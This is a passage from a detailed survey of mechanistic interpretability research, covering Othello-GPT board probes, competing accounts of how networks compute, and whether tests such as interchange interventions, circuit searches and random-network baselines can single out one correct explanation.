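Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, re-analysed the random-games checkpoint. They changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 percent with the black and white labels.

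A board with two squares shows why the labels matter. Suppose that the first square holds a black disc and the second a white one, and that the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". On black's turn it stores (+1, −1). If the same discs are there on white's turn, it stores (−1, +1). For the first square, there are four cases:

| Disc | Player to move | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
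| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read the stored value. A linear probe for "black" can use a weighted sum of the stored value and whose turn it is. The two rows with a black disc have opposite stored values and one turn for each player, and so do the two rows with a white disc. The probe's scores for the black rows therefore have the same total as its scores for the white rows, whatever the weights, so no cut-off can put both black rows above it and both white rows below it. A non-linear probe can succeed by checking whether the stored value matches the turn, which is the XOR function again.

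The black/white probe's 75 percent also flatters it. About 47 percent of squares in Li's data were empty. A probe that got all of those right and scored 75 percent overall would be right about only 53 percent of the discs, little better than a coin toss. (Li's own best linear probe would reach 61 percent on the same assumption.)

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) made a similar point by comparing linear probes with a simple predictor on the same checkpoint. The predictor used a record of who had played on each square and when, but did not compute flips. It got 80 percent of squares right, while the linear black/white probe got 74 percent. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the predictor reached 81 percent and the linear probe 99 percent.

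The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding one fixed direction to the activations at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, about the same as Li's more elaborate method. Erasing a disc by adding an "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02 errors.

Li's team and Nanda's team both found that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. Nanda's team wrote that their results did not contradict the earlier study, but they did overturn its claim that the representation is essentially non-linear. Li's team had looked for the colours a spectator sees, whereas the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". Nanda's team describes this as a danger of projecting the analyst's preconceptions onto a network.

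A later description adds structure to the linear account. Linear probes need 192 directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that combines one vector for the square with another for its state. It reached 99 percent accuracy with 57.5 percent as many adjustable numbers, and edits made through it also left almost no errors. The 192 directions can be calculated from the new probe, so both accounts can be right.

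### The same result in other networks

These three studies are not fully independent, because Wattenberg worked on all of them. Two outside studies support the linear result. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes and achieved near-perfect edits. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own networks and found that linear probes on an eight-layer network reached 99.5 percent accuracy with the labels "mine" and "yours" and about 75 percent with "black" and "white".

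Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. Even a network with one layer and one head chose legal moves about 95 percent of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks. But editing the board representation in those networks did not change their moves as expected, whereas a network with four layers and one head responded to edits. An analyst using only probes would have explained all these networks the same way, although the smallest ones apparently did not use the board representation.

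Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples, and very similar board features across the models. This is good evidence of universality in what these networks represent, but weaker evidence of universality in how they compute it, since networks can compute similar features in different ways.

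### When the moves come before the board

Nanda and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT always computes the board before the legal moves. If it does, the full board should be available at an earlier layer than the moves. They found the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the network's top choices were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when the probes had to get only 90 percent of the squares right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

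Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may then be enough, such as ones that check whether an empty square has the right neighbours. Hazineh and colleagues also suspect that their network relies on "surface statistics" late in the game, after finding that edits worked best in the middle layers and in early positions.

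The two teams got different results from their edits, however. When Nanda's team edited positions after move 30, the network still averaged only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The difference may be due to procedure. Hazineh's team edited one layer at a time, while Nanda's team edited every layer, having found that editing too few had no effect. A single-layer edit may fail even when the network uses its representation of the board, because the other layers still contain the old position.

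### A bag of heuristics

None of this explains how the network works out the board. A short program would replay the game, updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do that for a long game, because it has only eight layers to carry out up to 60 updates.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concluded that Othello-GPT most likely uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It fires regardless of who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the mistake. It doesn't fire for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

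The team found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs in a line can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2 percent of these patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6 percent under a looser standard. In most of the layers with such neurons, ablating one lowered the probability of the move its pattern makes legal by an average of 1.5 percent and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, ablation instead raised that probability by 15 percent. The neurons there seem to suppress moves that would otherwise get too much probability.

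Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. (This is not the Singh who studied induction heads.) They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the board state and the latest move. In one late layer, the trees fitted 913 of 2,048 neurons well. Replacing the well-fitted neurons with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, while ablating those neurons reduced it sharply.

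A more specific test had a weaker result. The team took one pattern at a time and ablated only the neurons whose trees responded to it. Outside the central squares, the probability of the matching move fell to less than 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent for control patterns, which made the same move legal in another way. The neurons therefore work as their trees describe, but in most cases the network could still predict the move without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms.

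Sparse autoencoders, which unlike probes are trained without board labels, have been less successful at recovering the board. One 2024 report found only 9 of 180 board features with them, although linear probes could read almost every square. Failing to find a feature this way is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites this report among the evidence that sparse autoencoders recover the board, which overstates the report's result. Another 2024 study used sparse autoencoder features to trace circuits in Othello-GPT without patching.

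### Is a list of rules an algorithm?

Readers of the post by Lin and colleagues objected that any fast parallel computation would look like a bag of heuristics. A program that checks for legal moves may consist of a few nested loops, but the processor running it performs a long series of local checks. A transformer has to do many of those checks at once, with separate neurons for separate squares. An analyst who examined the neurons one by one would see only the checks, whether or not they followed a simple scheme.

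On this argument, the question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, even though the neuron for A4 ignores other squares. The wide coverage of the 1,036 patterns is some evidence that it could, since a haphazard collection would probably leave larger gaps. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes flipping with a family of rules that share one template, in which a number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction before a "yours" disc. If most of the network's rules follow templates like this, "a bag of heuristics" and "an algorithm that runs in parallel" are two names for the same account. Lin and colleagues themselves did not rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

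### Does the network treat the same board as the same?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both of Li's checkpoints using only their outputs. The *compression* test checks whether a model treats the same continuations as legal after two different openings that lead to the same board. When two openings lead to different boards, the *distinction* test checks whether the model treats some continuation as legal after only one of them. A perfect score on each test is 1.

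| Network | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. The team counted a move as accepted if the network gave it a probability of at least 1 percent. A pair of openings failed if, in even one of 30 sampled continuations, the network accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after the other. This cut-off suits a network trained on random games, which spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. A network trained on expert games gives many legal but weak moves a probability near 1 percent, so small fluctuations in those probabilities could make it fail.

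In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the team let each network play out games but sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. With no replacements, both networks produced legal games. When the team replaced 10 percent of moves, 97 percent of games from the random-games network were still legal, compared with 5 percent from the championship network.

Li's non-linear probes got about six squares per board wrong on the championship network, more than five times as many as on the other network. This already suggested that its representation was poorer, so Vafa and colleagues overstate the case when they say that earlier tests had failed to separate the two networks. Their new tests showed how badly the poorer representation hurt the network's play. Vafa's team found a similar pattern in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. These nearly always predicted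 a legal turn, but the street maps implied by their routes contained impossible streets. Here too, the network trained on random routes handled detours best.

### What each account predicts on unusual boards

The two accounts clearly conflict only in their strongest forms. In the strongest form of the first, the network always builds an accurate model of the board and chooses every move from it. In the strongest form of the second, the network has only local rules about sequences of moves, with no intermediate model of the board. These strong forms lead to different predictions in at least five situations.

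| Situation | With an accurate board | With local rules and no board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit creates a board that no legal game can reach | Moves fit the edited board | Moves fit the original game | 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit |
| The game starts with an opening left out of training | Moves stay legal | More moves are illegal | 0.02% illegal |
| Two openings lead to the same board | Same continuations | Sometimes different ones | Compression of 0.98 for random games, 0.00 for championship games |
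| Random legal moves replace 10% of the network's choices | Games stay legal | Games break down | 97% legal for random games, 5% for championship games |
| The game is nearly over | The board comes first, with few errors | Moves can come first, with more errors | Moves often come first, and illegal moves get 7.1% of the probability at move 58 |

The 7.1 percent comes from Cao and colleagues, who added up the probability of all illegal moves at each stage of 1,000 games. It can be much higher than Li's 0.01 percent because Li's team counted only cases where the network's top choice was illegal.

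For the random-games checkpoint, the first four rows are strong evidence that the network uses a model of the board, though the last row suggests that it takes shortcuts late in the game. The championship checkpoint looks much more like a set of rules that work only in familiar games. Both networks are called Othello-GPT, so the claim that "Othello-GPT has a world model" is true of the random-games network but doubtful for the championship one.

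However, Lin and colleagues did not defend the strongest form of the heuristics account. Their rules write to the board representation in the early layers and read from it in the later ones, so finding the rules is further evidence that the network represents the board. The board account mostly describes what the network represents, and the heuristics account mostly describes how the network computes it, as the partial-accounts view would predict.

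They may still disagree about that computation, and the table gives little evidence about it. Editing the board skips the step in which the network computes the board, so a successful edit shows only that the later rules work on strange boards. Random legal moves don't test the network on anything unusual either, because it was trained on them. A better test would use legal games in which the known rules give wrong answers. For example, a move to A4 might flip discs only in another direction and leave the discs on B4 and C4 with the opponent. The neuron for A4 would then wrongly indicate that those two discs had flipped. If the network's rare errors cluster in such positions, it probably relies on a collection of imperfect rules, since a general procedure would have no particular reason to fail there. Lin and colleagues suggested studying the errors for this purpose, but Cao's team sorted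 them only by stage of the game and by the type of rule broken.

Analysts could also test the computation by varying the game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a family of games by their starting board, the rule for which moves are legal, and the rule for how a move changes the board. Analysts could change only the last rule, retrain the network, and see whether this changes the neurons that compute the board but not those that select legal moves.

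## Whether the tests single out one explanation

Further experiments might show whether Othello-GPT follows a general procedure or a large set of local rules, but only if the wrong explanations fail them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* checked this by counting how many explanations of a network pass the field's usual tests. If exactly one passes, the explanation is identifiable. These counts keep the tests fixed, so disagreement caused by analysts' settings is a separate problem.

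### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues call starting from a circuit *where-then-what* and starting from an algorithm *what-then-where*. Each strategy has its own tests.

In the circuit-first strategy, a circuit passes if it gives the same output as the whole network on every input. An interpretation gives each neuron a meaning, such as "both inputs are 1", and passes if the meanings are consistent, so that the values in one layer imply the values in the next.

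The test in the algorithm-first strategy is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which applies the same patch to the algorithm and the network and checks whether they respond in the same way.

For example, an algorithm might have two gates, where the first computes G = A AND B and the second computes output = G OR C. An analyst suspects that one neuron holds G and tests this with a base input (A, B, C) = (0, 0, 0) and a source input (1, 1, 0).

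1. In the algorithm, G is 1 on the source input. Inserting that value into the base run gives 1 OR 0, so the output should be 1.
2. In the network, the analyst copies the neuron's activation from the source run into the base run.
3. The pair counts as a match if the network also outputs 1.

The eight possible inputs make 64 pairs of base and source, and the accuracy is the share of pairs that match. Suppose the label is wrong and the neuron holds only B. After the patch, the network computes (0 AND 1) OR 0, which is 0, so this pair does not match. But 56 of the 64 pairs would still match, giving a score of 87.5 percent. A wrong label can therefore get a high score, and Méloux and colleagues counted only perfect scores.

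### A network small enough to list everything

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit.

With the circuit-first strategy, 85 different circuits reproduced the network perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. One reason there are so many is that a neuron's activation is continuous, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off between "off" and "on". For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. It is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. Each choice allows different interpretations of later neurons.

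For the algorithm-first strategy, the team tested two candidate algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly. A mapping is a way to place an algorithm's variables in the network, and it is minimal if no other mapping subsumes it. The team found 159 perfect minimal mappings.

The team then trained many such networks on simple logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. (These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation.) Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

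When the team trained a network on more gates in parallel, they found fewer explanations for each gate, probably because the network had less spare capacity. The decline levelled off after four gates. This is mildly encouraging for explaining language models, which have to do many things with the same weights.

The team could not list every circuit in a larger network, so it listed those in part of one. It trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using MNIST images, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the full network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

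### How many of the alternatives are trivial?

Thousands of explanations are less worrying if most of them restate one another. The paper's appendix lets readers check this for a second XOR network of the same size. The circuit-first strategy gave 114,230 interpretations of this network. The algorithm-first strategy gave 12 mappings, which belong to 4 of the 56 formulas the team tried.

Two of the four formulas are:

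- not (A and B), and also (A or B)
- not [(A and B), or neither A nor B]

These two formulas are the same statement in different words, and their mappings use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas also restate each other. They compute XOR in full and then check again that at least one input is 1, which adds nothing. Counting restatements only once reduces the four formulas to two and the 12 mappings to six.

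The remaining differences are mostly about location. Analysts can assign "A or B" to either of two neurons in the first hidden layer. Both assignments pass the patching test, so both neurons have the predicted effect. The two accounts conflict only if each includes the claim that its neuron is the only one that does.

The circuit-first list also contains near-duplicates. In one circuit, two of the 24 interpretations differ only in the last gate, which ignores one of its inputs in one version and requires that input to be 1 in the other. No ordinary input to the network produces the combination of values on which the two versions disagree, but an analyst could create it by patching and rule one version out. Some of the 114,230 interpretations therefore pass only because they are tested against the network's normal operation. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests but did not count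 how many explanations would pass them.

The comparison with classical mechanics also works better for some alternatives than for others. Physicists can translate a Lagrangian description into a Hamiltonian one and back without losing anything. The two XOR formulas above can be translated in the same way, but two accounts that predict different results from the same edit can't. The Pythia circuits that Makou and colleagues compared fall in between, since they contain mostly different connections but do the same job about equally well.

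### Any algorithm in any network

The XOR counts assume that each variable of the algorithm sits in particular neurons. In practice, analysts usually allow a variable to be spread over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed how much easier it is to find a variable this way.

They studied *causal abstraction*, the theory behind interchange interventions. On this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm's makes the two respond alike to interventions. The translation is a reversible function called an *alignment map*, written φ, which turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. The analyst applies φ to the layer's activations from a base run and a source run, replaces some of the base run's numbers with the source run's, and converts the result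 back with φ⁻¹. If φ changes nothing, the algorithm's variables correspond to single neurons. If φ is a rotation, they correspond to directions in the space of activations, as in distributed alignment search. A non-linear φ can be far more complicated than a rotation.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

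1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply activations that produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

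The experiments also succeeded on networks that break the theorem's fifth condition. The team tried to fit a simple algorithm for indirect object identification to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the fit was almost perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Restricting the map φ to rotations restores much of the test's value. For the largest of these models, the fit with rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, though it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. But the restriction is justified only if the network stores the relevant information along directions, and there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled rule for how complicated the map may be.

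Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove every false match either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B followed it with a singular or plural verb, a rule English doesn't have. The model has one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that affects the verb, and the map joined them. This resembles the dormant pathways in the dispute over GPT-2 small, except that neither direction has to be inactive or disconnected from the output.

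The second false match is harder to spot because the algorithm is plausible. When adding two-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B might store whether to carry a one. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a two-dimensional part of the activations that seemed to control the carry. When the team deleted that part, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other components might have compensated, but the model probably wasn't using that part to carry. The team also proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations can produce such false matches.

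Testing an explanation on new inputs is a better check. The 2025 team fitted a non-linear map on prompts with one set of names, and the map failed on prompts with different names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relies on this kind of failure. It accepts that, on a minimal definition, every suitable network implements every algorithm, much as the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued about physical systems in general. But it holds that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new situations, which an artificial mapping is unlikely to do. Ruling out bad explanations then depends on the choice of test inputs rather than on the definition, and two explanations could still make the same predictions on every input that anyone tries.

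### Alternatives in pretrained language models

Tiny networks trained on logic gates may be a poor guide to language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, again on indirect object identification. They penalized the search for reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name on every prompt but shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Across 20 circuits, only 11 connections appeared in every one.

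However, this test was easy to pass. A circuit only had to score the right name above the wrong one, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The team even found a circuit of three connections that did so on 86.7 percent of prompts. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7 and then to the output. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, lowers the logit of the right name in the full model. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend. It probably attends to all the words equally and suppresses "John" more than "Mary" only because "John" appears twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that the full model doesn't use.

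Removing the three connections from the larger circuits cut their average accuracy to 52.3 percent, so many of these circuits may depend on the same shortcut. The team could still find accurate circuits without these connections, but only by searching separately for each order of the names.

Part of the variety came from a permissive test. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the name right with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 6 percent to 34 percent under the stricter test, which still leaves some circuits far from identical.

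### Every subset of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) extended exhaustive counting to language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time, which have 4,096 subsets. The study used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families.

One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Simba. The models then answered "Simba". Across all such questions, this patch made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, whereas patching 12 random neurons never did.

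Changing the answer rarely required the full set of neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in the Qwen model, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence by the *margin*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

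Simple arithmetic may explain much of the pattern. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons change the answer, so three separate subsets of four can each do it. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and two subsets of eight chosen from 12 must overlap. The model could be using the neurons in the same way in both cases. So the finding may reflect how far the model was from changing its answer rather than how many mechanisms it has. A lack of separate subsets also does not show that the group is unique, because Yavuz did not look for alternatives outside the 12 chosen neurons.

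A further experiment shows that a standard control, comparison with random neurons, can misleadingly suggest that selected neurons carry the answer. In a smaller Qwen model, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. However, replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they apparently carried nothing specific to any one of them.

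In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers often confuse passing a test with ruling out other explanations. None of the 10 papers they audited had a section on the assumptions under which its tests would single out one explanation. They want researchers to list these assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For Chen's circuits, one such assumption would be that a circuit that picks the right name does so the same way the full model does.

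### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing among explanations by asking only whether two networks share one. Their method, which they call Congruity, rests on the idea that if two networks use the same algorithm, suitable changes to one should make its internal activity look like the other's. It has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. The variants should keep the original's algorithm.
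2. Check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. "Closer" means easier to convert into one another by a linear transformation.
3. Repeat with many variants. If p is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is at least as close, the score is 1 − |2p − 1|.

The score is therefore 0 if a network's own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time.

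Sun and Toneva calibrated their method on the hand-coded sorting and counting networks described earlier, then applied it to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one throughout the Pythia family. If the result holds up, an analyst could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to a version with 2.8 billion weights.

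When two accounts describe separately trained networks, the score could help show whether the analysts disagree or the networks differ. But it can't show which explanation of a network is right, and multiple circuits are still a problem for it. Sun and Toneva made the variants for GPT-2 and Pythia by altering components outside the circuits published in earlier studies. If several circuits can do the task, some of those components may belong to another one, and altering them could change the algorithm that the variants are supposed to preserve.

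## Whether agreement shows that an account is right

Two analysts can agree because they share methods or expectations, as proponents of the non-uniqueness view point out. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence for an account if they would have been unlikely to agree on it had it been false.

### Two reports that count as one

An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose a proposed account has a probability of 0.5 of being true. An analyst who studies the network reports this account with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one report, the probability that the account is true is

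(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

If a second analyst works independently and reports the same account, the 0.8 and the 0.3 each count twice:

(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.88.

If the second analyst copies the first, the second report adds no evidence that the account is true, because the analyst would have written it even if the account were false.

| What follows the first report | Probability that the account is true |
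|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 |
| A second analyst copies it | 0.73 |
| A second analyst copies it half the time and otherwise works independently, and reports the same account | 0.79 |
| An independent analyst reports the same account | 0.88 |
| An independent analyst does not report it | 0.43 |

Two analysts count as independent here only if, once we know whether an account is true, knowing one analyst's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Analysts who have never met can fail this condition if they use the same software. If a flaw in the software produces the same false account for everyone who uses it, a hundred users provide no more evidence than one.

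A stricter test can provide better evidence than a second analyst. The compact proofs for group multiplication are one attempt at such a test. If a method has only a 0.1 chance of producing the account when the account is false, a single report raises the probability that the account is right to 0.89. If a method produces the account equally often whether it is true or false, no number of independent reports will help. So it matters how often standard methods give a convincing answer when there is nothing to find or when a different answer is right.

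### Donkey Kong transistors

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a chip whose design is completely known. The study used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors while the chip starts one of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

They first removed one transistor at a time, which is ablation applied to a chip. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that a particular game happens to depend on, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not specialized for Donkey Kong.

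Other methods gave similarly plausible results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Another method treated one region as influencing another if its past activity helped predict the other's. It found some real connections and missed others. A search for patterns across all the transistors recovered the chip's clock signal, which is real but reveals little about how the chip computes.

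The simulated chip is deterministic, so a second laboratory that repeated the removals would get exactly the same list of Donkey Kong transistors, and both laboratories could draw the same wrong conclusion from it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Activation patching with closely matched prompts is an attempt at that kind of isolation, so their result is stronger evidence against simple ablation than against interpretability methods as a whole.

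### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no mechanism for any task, so a method that finds one there produces a false result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that this happens. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people expressing emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to these emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

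Several kinds of interpretability method have failed similarly, by giving plausible results on random networks. Maps showing which parts of an image a network relies on can still look sensible after the network's weights are randomised. Probes can read information accurately from random networks, and sparse autoencoders find features in them that people judge interpretable. Méloux's and Sutter's teams found that searches for circuits and for matching algorithms can also succeed on random networks.

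The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised versions of the network:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and score the explanation, for instance by a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Randomise the network's weights, apply the same method and score the result. Repeat this B times.
3. Count the randomised networks, k, that score at least as well as the trained one.
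4. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

A small p means randomised networks rarely do as well as the trained one. If 4 of 100 randomised networks match it, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With only 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, also just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

The team tried this on probes that predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 randomised ones at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so the probe itself can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. When probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks.

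The team probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. Other researchers had treated success at this as a sign of a world model. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance. When the team kept those embeddings and randomised everything after them, the last layer still explained about 38 percent. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so they do add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

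If two teams had probed BERT for sentiment and compared their results only with guessing, they would have agreed at every layer. Their agreement would have been almost no evidence that the model computes sentiment at those layers. BERT may still have this information, but the probes can't show that training put it there.

Beating random networks is also a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because a wrong account of a trained network can pass it. The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. An analyst who sets B to zero finds that A alone reproduces the output, and one who sets A to zero finds the same of B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help choose between them, since each has one unit.

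Now suppose that two analysts use a program that tries to delete A first. Both will report that the circuit is B, and they will agree because the program starts with A. But they are wrong, because if the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network under every such intervention. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates, so the paper recommends that analysts report every explanation that fits their tests, with a measure of uncertainty, rather than pick one.

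### Casper's two secret rules

Researchers can measure how often analysts are right if someone knows the answer in advance. One approach is to compile a program into a network's weights, as in the tiny transformers that Miller and colleagues used. Another is to train a network on a secret rule and ask others to recover it. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two tests of the second kind from 2023, which were meant to stop interpretability researchers from choosing only problems they could already solve.

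The first network classified images of handwritten digits. The secret rule compared each image with a single picture of a 1. Images that were very similar to it or very different from it got one label, and those in between got the other. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out the rule and how the network implements it. One group of neurons detects the picture, another detects its negative, and the network gives the first label if either group responds strongly. Their account also did well under causal scrubbing, which left about 94 percent of the network's answers unchanged.

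But Casper had published the picture as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule just by playing with the network, without interpreting its internals. So finding a planted rule doesn't prove that anyone has explained the mechanism. The challenges weren't trivial, though, since several other people who tried them told Casper they had got stuck.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives one of two labels. The rule behind the labels combined several inequalities with a repeating pattern. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover it, and argued that the network hadn't learned it either. They concluded that the network had mostly memorised its training examples and labelled new pairs by their resemblance to old ones. On their account, the embeddings provide two filters, and the MLP checks whether an input passes both. They also argued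 that attention contributes little, since fixing every head's attention at its average left 92.9 percent of the answers unchanged. Casper accepted this as a solution, with a qualification.

Another analyst then studied the same checkpoint and gave a different account in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. The inputs can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each possible first number and a colour for each of the two labels. The analyst proposed that the network learns a colour pattern for each row, such as "blue then red", and roughly where the colour changes. Four deliberately chosen neurons, out of the network's 1,024, reproduced 98.7 percent of its answers.

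The second analyst repeated the attention experiment and also got 92.9 percent. Letting two of the eight heads vary again raised the figure to 98.9 percent, which the analyst took as a sign that those heads carry useful information about the second number. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had suggested that the variation in attention is noise that the rest of the network has adapted to. If so, restoring the heads that vary most would also restore most of the answers, so the measurement doesn't show which account is right.

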